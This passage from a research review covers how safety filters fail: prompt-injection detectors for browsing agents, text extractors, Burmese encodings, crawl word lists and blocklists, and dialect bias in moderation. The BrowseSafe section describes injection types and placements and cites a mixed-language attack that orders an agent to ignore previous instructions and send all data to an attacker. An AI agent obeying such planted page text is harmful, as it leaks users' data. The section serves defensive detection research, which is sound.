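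L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

- x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its control.
- f(x) is the detector's score for a page, where a higher score means that an injection is more likely.
- BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label (1 for attacked, 0 for harmless).
- softplus(z) is log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows with z.
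- m is the desired gap between the two scores, and λ sets how much the gap counts. The text detector uses m = 0.5 and λ = 0.75.

Suppose the detector gives the attacked page a score of 2 and the control 1.5. The first part of the formula is then 0.91, mostly because the control's score is too high. The gap between the scores is exactly 0.5, so the second part is 0.75 × log 2, or 0.52, and the total is 1.43. If training lowers the control's score to −1.5, the total falls to 0.20. The first part trains the detector to score a page on its own, as it must in use, and the second trains it to tell two nearly identical pages apart.

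The text detector trains on the passage around the injection and the matching passage of the control. In use, it scores a page in overlapping 512-token windows and takes the highest score, so one suspicious passage is enough to flag a long page. Each view has its own threshold.

The detector, which was trained on every format, reached an F1 of 0.98 on HTML and 0.93 on each of Markdown, accessibility trees and screenshots. It flagged 1.4% of harmless pages in HTML, 5.8% as accessibility trees, 6.1% as screenshots and 7.4% in Markdown, over five times the HTML rate. Stricter thresholds reduced false alarms to about 1% of harmless pages in every text format, but lowered F1 to about 0.90 on Markdown and accessibility trees.

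At its normal thresholds, BrowseSafe-Guard had a higher F1 in every view than any larger model, although Claude Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms in Markdown and accessibility trees. The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, which trained on pages from the same collection as the test, while the other models had only written instructions. Chen and colleagues report no test on unseen websites and no version trained without the pairs, so it isn't clear how much the pairing contributed.

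### Foreign words, distractors and placement

In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built the earlier benchmark from 14,719 HTML pages with synthetic injections. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's recall and the share of harmless pages it doesn't flag, and averaged the results over more than 20 models and settings.

Multilingual attacks were the hardest of the 11 types to detect, with an average balanced accuracy of 76%, compared with 80–85% for the others. A detector that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the benchmark also did worst on these attacks, scoring 82%, compared with 89–96% on the other types. They conclude that detectors rely heavily on English. Some of these attacks mix languages. The example in the paper begins with an order in French to ignore previous instructions and continues in English with an order to send all data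 to an attacker.

Distractors are harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as code comments, hidden form fields and text for screen readers. Balanced accuracy was about 90% on pages without distractors and 81% on pages with three, and adding more made little difference. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that tests on very simple pages make detectors look better than they are.

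Models were better at finding hidden injections than visible ones. Balanced accuracy was about 91% for injections in code comments and 87% for hidden text, but only 75% for injections in visible paragraphs. (It was even lower for footers and table cells, but there were only 15 footer pages and two table-cell pages.) Placement may not fully explain the gap, because the visible injections were also better disguised. The team inserted the hidden injections unchanged, but had a language model rewrite visible paragraphs so that the attack blended in.

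To see what their detector could generalise to, Zhang and colleagues trained new versions with part of the data held out.

| What the detector had not seen in training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing held out | 0.91 |
| The websites in the test | 0.94 |
| The types of attack in the test | 0.86 |
| The placements in the test | 0.79 |

The detector did no worse on unfamiliar websites, whereas every model in the Sophos test lost more than half of its accuracy. One reason is that this detector reads the page, while the Sophos models had only the address. Another is that the team took text from real websites but wrapped it in HTML from eight template styles, so an "unseen" website had unfamiliar text in a familiar kind of page. The large drop for unseen placements suggests that unfamiliar structure can be a bigger problem than an unfamiliar site.

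### What text extractors lose

A filter can't detect text that an extractor has already removed. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared 13 extractors on recent, mostly English pages. It calculated F1 by comparing the words each extractor returned with the words in the page's actual main content. The table shows F1 scores for four extractors on the development set.

| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | MinerU-HTML | rs-trafilatura |
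|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Technical documentation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Forum threads | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Products | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Product categories | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Extractors do well on articles, which most earlier tests used. On forums, where the comments are the content, many extractors treat anything labelled as a comment as clutter and delete it. A hate-speech filter may then receive a thread's title and few of its posts. Extractors can also keep too much. Resiliparse let through 23% of the snippets of clutter that Foley checked for, compared with 7% for Trafilatura. A filter could flag a page because of an advertisement left in the text.

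Foley wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, but it also scored highest on a separate set he had held out. His measure ignores word order, so an extractor that reordered the cleaning company's warning into dangerous advice would still get a perfect score.

The choice of extractor can determine which pages pass a filter. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawl through Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, then applied the same filtering steps to each result. Only 39% of the pages that survived at least once survived with more than one extractor. The steps select for quality and remove duplicates, so this figure is not direct evidence about harm filters. Each run may also keep a different copy of a duplicated page, which accounts for part of the mismatch. That part is small, because removing duplicates again from the combined data cut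 the amount of text by only 7–8%.

The extractors handle tables differently. In the pages Li and colleagues examined, jusText generally removed tables. Resiliparse kept them but sometimes merged columns, and Trafilatura converted them to Markdown but sometimes lost cell contents. The team then trained language models on pages with tables and asked them questions about other tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output got 11.9% right, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText.

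These tables held data. Text in a layout table may be more likely to survive extraction. jusText divides a page into blocks and prefers long ones made of full sentences, so it might keep a long paragraph inside a layout table while dropping short pieces like those on the cleaning company's page. Developers still have to allow for layout tables. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes MinerU-HTML, an extractor built around a small language model, which normally treats a table as one block but splits it when its structure suggests it is used for layout.

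### Whether old markup makes detection worse

Old pages are not always harder for extractors to read. Weninger and colleagues tested extractors from different years on 1,000 pages from ten large news sites, with 250 pages each from 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015. They measured precision, the share of the extracted words that belong to the article, and recall, the share of the article's words that the extractor kept.

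| Extractor (year) | Precision, 2000 pages | Recall, 2000 pages | Precision, 2015 pages | Recall, 2015 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTE (2001) | 76% | 93% | 21% | 85% |
| CCB (2008) | 85% | 87% | 23% | 74% |
| BoilerPipe (2010) | 94% | 86% | 83% | 69% |
| Eatiht (2015) | 82% | 76% | 88% | 63% |

All four extractors kept more of the article on pages from 2000 than on pages from 2015. The older extractors also kept far more clutter on the newer pages, partly because those pages had more of it. The article made up 46% of the text on an average page in 2000 and 20% in 2015. But the pages came from famous news sites, which had professional developers even in 2000, so the results may not apply well to a hobbyist's site with frames and nested tables.

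None of these studies isolates the effect of old markup on a safety filter. A controlled test would put the same text into modern HTML and into frames or layout tables, then compare one filter's verdicts on each version. BrowseSafe++ has a similar design, but it compares views of a single HTML page instead of different markup for the same text, and it excludes cases where conversion lost the injection.

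A filter will miss harmful text if the extractor drops it, and some models classify the same words differently when the format changes. Filters therefore probably make some errors on old pages. It is unknown how many they make, whether these are mainly missed harm or false alarms, and whether filters do worse on old pages than on new ones, which have more scripts and iframes. If a filter did badly on a sample of old sites, the cause could also be the sites' subjects, their vocabulary or their absence from the training data.

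### Burmese in two encodings

A filter can also be unable to read text because of how a computer stores the letters. Unicode, the international standard, gives every character a number. Burmese speakers long used another system, Zawgyi, which assigns some of the same numbers to different characters. Zawgyi text looks right on a device with a Zawgyi font but garbled on one that expects Unicode. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*, Zawgyi spread partly because people urgently needed information after events such as Cyclone Nargis, and telecoms companies used the most convenient system available.

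The order of the characters differs too. Burmese writers put the vowel *e* to the left of its consonant. For the syllable *ke*, Unicode stores the consonant before the vowel (code points 1000 and 1031), while Zawgyi stores the vowel first (1031 and 1000). A reader with the right font sees the same syllable, but a classifier gets two different sequences. A classifier that learned a slur from Unicode posts may not recognise it in Zawgyi.

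Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* (2019) adds that Zawgyi can store the same word in more than one way. A vowel can be stored before or after its consonant and look the same on the screen, as if "CAT" and "CTA" were displayed identically. One insult can therefore have several stored spellings, which splits its training examples among them. The Unicode Consortium explains that Unicode always stores a character the same way, so a search finds every instance.

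At the time, most devices in Myanmar still used the Zawgyi encoding. Facebook wrote that its first priority was to keep Zawgyi from interfering with its systems for detecting hate speech and other harmful content. It chose to convert all text to Unicode before running the classifiers, instead of training them on both encodings.

To do this, the software first has to work out which system a post uses, which is difficult because the two share the same code points. Facebook trained a model on public posts whose encoding it already knew. The model estimates whether a sequence of code points is more likely in Zawgyi or in Unicode. If Zawgyi is more likely, the software converts the post. Unicode's own conversion rules first replace each Zawgyi code point with its Unicode counterpart, then put the characters in the right order.

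If the first step mistakes Unicode text for Zawgyi, conversion garbles the text before it reaches the filter. Google's *Myanmar Tools*, the library on which Facebook based its approach, comes with a warning that older detectors based on hand-written rules can make this mistake with Shan and Mon, two minority languages of Myanmar. Google's library uses a trained model to avoid this, but Facebook found that detection was less accurate on short messages and comments. Some people also wrote the same post in both Zawgyi and Unicode to reach more readers, so a single label would be wrong for half of the post.

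Facebook explained why Zawgyi made harmful posts harder to detect, but it gave no accuracy figures from before and after the change, so its account doesn't show how many the filters missed. In a petition update, Saw Aung Myin (2025) reports that automatic conversion on Facebook and Messenger has ended. The update concerns the conversion of text for readers, not the conversion before classification. If Facebook also stopped converting posts before classification, its classifiers would again have to process any remaining Zawgyi posts unconverted.

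## What crawl filters remove and what they let through

A crawled page must pass several filters, in addition to extraction, before an AI model trains on it. Pipelines differ, but the usual order is an address blocklist, language identification, a word list, then quality and toxicity classifiers. The blocklist removes pages from known pornographic or malicious sites, often before extraction. The language identifier gives each page a confidence score, and developers drop pages that score too low. The word list mostly contains sexual terms and slurs.

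Most of what outsiders know about these filters comes from open datasets, some several years old. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that recent reports disclose less than earlier ones. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text. Filtering practice may also have changed less than the models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detecting other individual harms to future versions.

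### Two pages on their way to a training set

Suppose a midwife in Malaysia writes about when it is safe to have sex after giving birth. She writes in English, adds a few paragraphs in Malay and publishes the page on a free blogging platform. Someone else posts an explicit pornographic story in Kinyarwanda, a language spoken mostly in Rwanda and Uganda, on a domain registered last month. (Both pages are invented.)

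| Filter | The midwife's page | The pornographic story |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Dropped if the list includes the whole blogging platform | Kept, because the domain is too new to be on the list |
| Language identification | Dropped from an English dataset if the Malay paragraphs lower its score too far | Kept, possibly under the wrong language |
| English word list | Dropped for the word "sex" | Kept, unless it contains a listed English word |
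| Quality or toxicity classifier | At risk, because it is personal and addresses the reader as "you" | Hard to predict if the classifier learned from English |

A pipeline needs only one of these filters to lose the midwife's page, while the story stays in unless one of them catches it.

### What the C4 word list removed

The best-studied word list is the one used to filter C4, an English dataset that Google used to train its T5 model. The list began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4's developers dropped every page that contained any word on it.

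Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so such a rule is more likely to remove long documents such as medical guides and court judgments.

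The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may still have contained slurs or abuse. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

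The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on tweets, so it may have mislabeled longer web pages. It may also have associated African American English with slang that is on the list.

Pages in African American English made up 0.07% of the finished dataset. The removal rate implies that they would have made up only about 0.11% without the word list. The list made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage came from the crawl, other filters or the dialect model's failure to recognise such pages. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to build training datasets.

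### Quality filters and small websites

OpenAI selected text for GPT-3 using a classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection and found that 1% of its domains supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian supplying the most. The classifier's examples of good writing therefore came largely from popular websites.

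The researchers rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which are similar in purpose but come from very different places. They compared schools' average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, holding other factors constant. Schools in entirely rural counties scored about 7 points lower than schools in entirely urban ones. Scores were 1 point higher where local house prices were twice as high, and also where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

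Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The classifier scored unreliable news sites as highly as reliable ones, so it is a poor guide to whether a page is true.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of sites, using "about" pages to identify who was behind 10.3 million of them. They then ran six quality filters and four language identifiers on one other page from each site. For most of the filters, they simulated dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A classifier like GPT-3's would have dropped 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. One trained only on Wikipedia would have dropped 22% of pages from sites about cleaning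 and similar services.

Simple rules also removed far more pages from some kinds of sites than from others. The rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, which check things like length, repetition and common English words, removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion pages were product listings that probably relied on pictures, so removing them may have done little harm to a text model.

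Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, so small sites did not always do worse. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of those by organisations. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's GDP and its pages' scores, but English pages from Asia tended to score low. One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained local names that the software mistook for another language, while others, like the midwife's, did mix languages. The study probably understates this problem, because the researchers started with pages that another identifier had already classified as English.

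Quality filters, which don't target harm, remove far more text than filters that do. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on English pages from the August 2024 crawl and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed 0.1% to 4% of mentions, depending on the filter and the group of people, while two quality filters removed 11% to 45%.

Only the harm filters affect women most, though the researchers conclude this about filtering in general. The C4 word list removed more mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%), but the quality filter based on Reddit links removed more mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%).

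### A school blocklist outside English

Many training datasets rely on UT1, a set of blocklists from Toulouse Capitole University in France, and so inherit its errors. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools usually use UT1 to control internet access, and both people and automated tools add to it. Its adult section had about 3.7 million entries at the time.

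*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an attempt to correct errors in a blocklist. The developers applied the list to 832 million pages, and it matched 6 million. They then manually checked every address that had matched more than 4,000 times. They found fewer than 100 wrongly blocked domains, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, but these accounted for a significant part of the blocked pages. Checking the biggest sites first was a sensible use of time, but a wrongly listed site with 50 pages would never have reached the reviewers, so any remaining errors are mostly among small sites.

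Evidence on how well the list works outside English is indirect. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that UT1 includes "some Japanese websites". The dataset's developers improved its coverage by also blocking sites where enough pages contained banned expressions or the name of a dating site. They set the thresholds by hand and accepted that they would block many harmless sites.

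*GlotCC* (2024), a dataset for minority languages, labels pages that match the UT1 blocklist but keeps them, mainly because the list has too many false positives. It adds a list of pornographic words, but most of them are Chinese.

These decisions suggest that UT1 misses adult sites in other languages, but they don't show how many. Measuring that would take an independent list of adult sites in, say, Japanese or Swahili. The Japanese team could also fill gaps by hand because it worked on a single language, but a team that processes a thousand languages can't do that for each one.

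### Wrong languages and leftover pornography

In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked what text had survived filtering in less common languages. Their 51 volunteers, who together knew roughly 70 languages, read up to 100 lines from each of 205 language samples in five public datasets. No sentences were correct in 15 of the samples, and fewer than half were usable in 87. The unusable sentences were mostly in the wrong language, mistranslated or not language at all.

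The volunteers also flagged pornography. In CCAligned, a dataset of sentences paired with translations, it made up more than 10% of the sample in 11 languages. The average across languages was 5.3%, while the other four datasets averaged below 1%.

A comparison of two of those datasets, OSCAR and mC4, suggests that word lists work less well in small languages. OSCAR's developers used no harm filter, while mC4's developers dropped pages containing listed words.

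| Dataset | Pornography, each language counted equally | Pornography, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR (no word list) | 0.48% | 1.63% |
| mC4 (word list) | 0.36% | 0.08% |

Pornography was more common in the large languages than in the small ones in the dataset filtered without a word list, but less common in the dataset filtered with one. This is weak evidence, because a handful of lines in the largest languages could produce the pattern and the two datasets also differ in other ways.

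Averages weighted by language size explain why the quality problems had gone unnoticed. By that measure, 93% of the sentences in mC4 were correct. When the researchers counted each language equally, the figure fell to 72%.

Some of the wrong-language text came from languages the identifier did not support. Much of mC4's Shona section was Kinyarwanda, so the pornographic story could have ended up in that section. A word list or classifier designed for Shona would then have checked text in a different language.

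Stricter language identification can fix this but also discards good text. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a better identifier on the worst parts of CCAligned. The share of real Lingala in the Lingala section rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter also removed half of the real Lingala. The section shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to train a model.

### Thresholds for each language

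More recently, developers have adjusted their filters to each language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset covering over 1,000 languages, built from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots. Its language identifier, GlotLID, has labels for 1,880 languages, compared with 107 for the one used to build mC4. GlotLID also has labels for unsupported scripts and common kinds of noise, so less of this material ends up in the data for a real language.

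Earlier projects often used one confidence threshold for every language, such as 0.7 for mC4. This penalises languages that software easily confuses with a close relative. Penedo and colleagues calculate a threshold for each language from the scores of the pages labelled as that language:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median score − standard deviation}}

Suppose one language has a median score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Subtracting the standard deviation from the median gives a threshold of 0.87. For a language with a median of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the result is 0.20, which the formula raises to 0.3. In tests, models did best with thresholds above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian and around 0.3 for Swahili. Even this low threshold removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. The tests don't show how many of those pages were really in Swahili.

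The team tuned its pipeline on nine languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Thai, by training small models on the filtered text and testing their knowledge and reading comprehension. These tests measure how useful the text is for training, but not whether it contains pornography or abuse.

The adult-content blocklist is the same for every language because the developers apply it before they identify a page's language. GlotLID might put the Kinyarwanda story in the right section, but it would not remove it for being pornographic.

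### Images and their captions

Image generators learn from pairs of images and captions, which developers also collect from Common Crawl. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studies how the DataComp project filters these pairs. The project first removes pairs that classifiers flag as sexual or otherwise toxic, which leaves 12.8 billion. It then uses CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption fits its image, and keeps the top-scoring 30%.

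OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, and a CLIP filter keeps them more often than captions in other languages. In a sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs, it passed 48% of the English ones, which implies that the English share rose from 36% before filtering to about 57% after. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains and pairs whose captions mention LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than average.

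Groups that were already rare often lost the most, a pattern Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". In a sample of images with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software classified 42% more images as male than as female before CLIP-filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The researchers warn that such software makes mistakes about gender, and that the differences could partly reflect which websites have good captions.

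Both filters still let explicit text through. Using labels from the internet company Cloudflare, the researchers found 4,104 pairs from sexual, violent or extremist sites in a sample of about 400,000. They read the captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit. All 211 had passed the toxicity filter, and eleven had also passed the CLIP filter. Some of the 211 contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl".

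CLIP removed about 95% of the explicit captions, although nobody designed it to. The toxicity filter's recall is unknown because the researchers could see only what it had missed.

Hong and colleagues estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions in the full pool passed both filters. This range is too narrow for an estimate based on 11 examples, and 180,000 to 630,000 would be more realistic. The true number is probably higher still, because the count leaves out captions in other languages, explicit images with innocent captions, and any site that Cloudflare had not labelled as unsafe. The count is therefore least complete for obscure and non-English sites.

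### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some developers now try to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on topics such as dangerous viruses. Their stricter filter dropped every page with at least two of these terms, while a milder version sent those pages to a classifier for a second check.

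Filtering the training data lowered models' scores on a multiple-choice test about the removed subject. An unfiltered model got 43% and the filtered ones got 34–37%, where guessing would score 25%. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject. Their average scores on general tests stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

That last result somewhat supports the idea that wrongly removed pages make little difference, but general tests in English would not show whether a model had lost the midwife's knowledge.

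The word list alone dropped 8.4% of the pages, and most of these were probably harmless. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged only about one in nine of them. The listed terms include "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so a page about vaccination in pregnancy could easily contain two of them.

In tests, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents. About 90% of these were scientific papers or machine-written variations on them. The rest were 1,027 web pages that a language model had labelled, all chosen from pages the list had already flagged. The list could not miss any of these pages, so the 98% does not measure its recall on ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on this data may perform poorly on other kinds of text.

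They also used only an English web dataset. A page on the same subject in Russian or Korean would contain few of the English terms, so the word list would probably let it through. They did not test this, and they did not test obscure websites separately.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which explores removing single words or pieces of words instead of whole documents, notes that most leading AI developers already use some basic data filtering for safety.

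How much a missed page matters depends on the type of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise technical knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, so missing a few could undo some of the benefit. In earlier studies they discuss, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models that had seen it. Leaving some abusive text in a training set may therefore do less damage than leaving in a laboratory protocol.

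### How one filter's gaps reach the next

*BLOOM* (2022), a paper about a multilingual language model, argues that the biases of a crawl and of the filters applied to it add up. These biases could also carry over to later filters, because developers build new filters from models trained on filtered text. Researchers have measured only parts of this process.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
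| Filters drop some dialects, regions and subjects more than others | The C4, school newspaper and AboutMe studies | Measured, mostly in English and one filter at a time |
| Models do worse in languages with poor training text | Kreutzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between text quality and translation quality in 21 languages | Correlation only; the amount of text mattered more (0.66) |
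| Models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity | A 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, which Stranisci and Hardmeier cite | Measured |
| Developers use existing models to build or run new filters | O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama to choose terms and label pages; DataComp uses CLIP | Documented |
| The new filter fails on the same kinds of page as the old one | None of these studies compares two generations of filters | Inferred |

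The image datasets come closest to a complete loop, because researchers used CLIP to select the image-text pairs in LAION, another large dataset, and then trained new versions of CLIP on them. Hong and colleagues measured how one round of filtering changes the mix of languages and people but did not test whether a new CLIP would make a more biased filter than the original.

The missing experiment is possible for text with existing data, because Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the pages that the word list removed. Someone could train one model on each version, turn both into safety filters using the same labelled examples, and compare their errors on African American English or on medical pages about sex.

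## Which users and site owners bear the errors

When a filter makes errors, some people have harmless posts, pages or pictures blocked, and others face abuse that the filter missed. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that work as moderators, gives an example of each. One model flagged a harmless remark that someone made about themselves. Another let through the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

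### How one threshold treats two groups differently

Suppose a platform uses the same filter for posts in two dialects. Each dialect has 1,000 harmless posts and 100 abusive ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Dialect A, threshold 0.7 | Dialect B, threshold 0.7 | Dialect B, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 20 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Abusive posts missed | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

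At a threshold of 0.7, the filter catches 80% of the abuse in each dialect, but its false-positive rate is 2% in dialect A and 10% in dialect B. The platform could raise the threshold for dialect B until the false-positive rates match. Half of the abuse in dialect B would then get through, and much of it may be aimed at other speakers of the dialect.

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter flags 100 posts in dialect A and 180 in dialect B. Those totals alone don't show whether dialect B had more abuse or more false alarms.

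### African American English

The best-known study of dialect bias is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019). They trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, and estimated each tweet's dialect with a word-based model. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The corresponding rates for the second, which wrongly labelled tweets as abusive, were 26.0% and 4.5%.

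The first classifier, however, missed more of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English, labeling 7.9% of them harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

The first collection came from searches for terms associated with hate speech, so its harmless tweets are harder to classify than ordinary ones. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on a much larger collection of tweets. The first classifier flagged 38.7% of tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive and 18.5% of white-aligned ones. In a third collection, where users had reported their own race, it flagged 20.0% of tweets by African Americans and 13.5% of tweets by white users. Nobody had labelled these tweets for offensiveness, so the comparison relies on the researchers' assumption, stated in a footnote, that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect.

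Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweets' dialect and to 30.1% when they were encouraged to think about the author's likely race. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

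*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers trained on five different datasets all flagged tweets in African American English more often. The gap usually shrank, but did not disappear, when the comparison covered only tweets containing the same keywords.

Swear words explain much of why classifiers flag tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones, and the share that one classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. Four features of AAE grammar, such as "he be working", made little difference. However, this classifier's training data counted any profanity as offensive, so many of the original flags were correct by that definition. The definition puts a heavier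 burden on people who swear casually among friends.

Spelling can affect toxicity scores even without profanity. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I can't forget you", which Google's Perspective scored at 0.04 for toxicity, and "Cant fuhgit you", which it scored at 0.24. For the same pair, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.76 with Detoxify, an open classifier, and from 0.02 to 0.53 with a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased. Across six tools and four datasets, the study found that using more African American English expressions generally led to worse scores, even after controlling for grammar and types of words. The effect was weaker in transcripts of spoken interviews than in text from Twitter and YouTube.

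### Reclaimed slurs and newer moderation models

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are moving to language models that follow a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether such models can recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride. The test used 300 posts containing a slur for gay men, a slur for women or the n-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

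Four general language models and four moderation systems agreed poorly with the community's labels, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for the slur for women and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero. Labelling every post as reclaimed use would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed use. WildGuard, which was built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

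The community members had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderation filter often has no information about who wrote a post. The right label for some of these posts can't be determined without that information, so part of the disagreement reflects missing context.

When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language does not break the rules, its F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the instruction also lowered its scores for derogatory posts, so the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. This change would let some people speak more freely but leave others less protected.

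### Groups that face both errors

When a platform sets a filter's threshold, it has to choose between groups if one suffers the false alarms and another the missed abuse. If the same group suffers both, changing the threshold only replaces one harm with the other.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five commercial moderation services miss hate speech and flag harmless text. The services came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, and the researchers sent them about five million queries in 2024. On a set of machine-written statements in which most of the hate is implicit, the services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful statements. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

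The services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They tended to flag harmless sentences containing these words and to pass hateful ones that avoided them. As a result, they missed much of the implicit hate against LGBTQ+ people and wrongly flagged neutral statements about them, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate.

The same thing can happen to speakers of a language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages, using cases that native-speaking experts wrote or checked. The harmless cases resemble hate speech, for example because they quote it to criticise it, and the hateful cases contain no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for two guard models in four of the languages.

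| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless flagged | PolyGuard, hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards miss far more hate in Hindi than in English. They also flag less harmless text in Hindi than in the other languages, but this is because they flag less Hindi text of any kind, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. Arabic speakers face both kinds of error with PolyGuard, which flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi.

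These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because the cases are deliberately difficult. The guards were built to check requests to AI models, so hate speech on social media is outside their intended use. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems, but they used public tests that others can repeat.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

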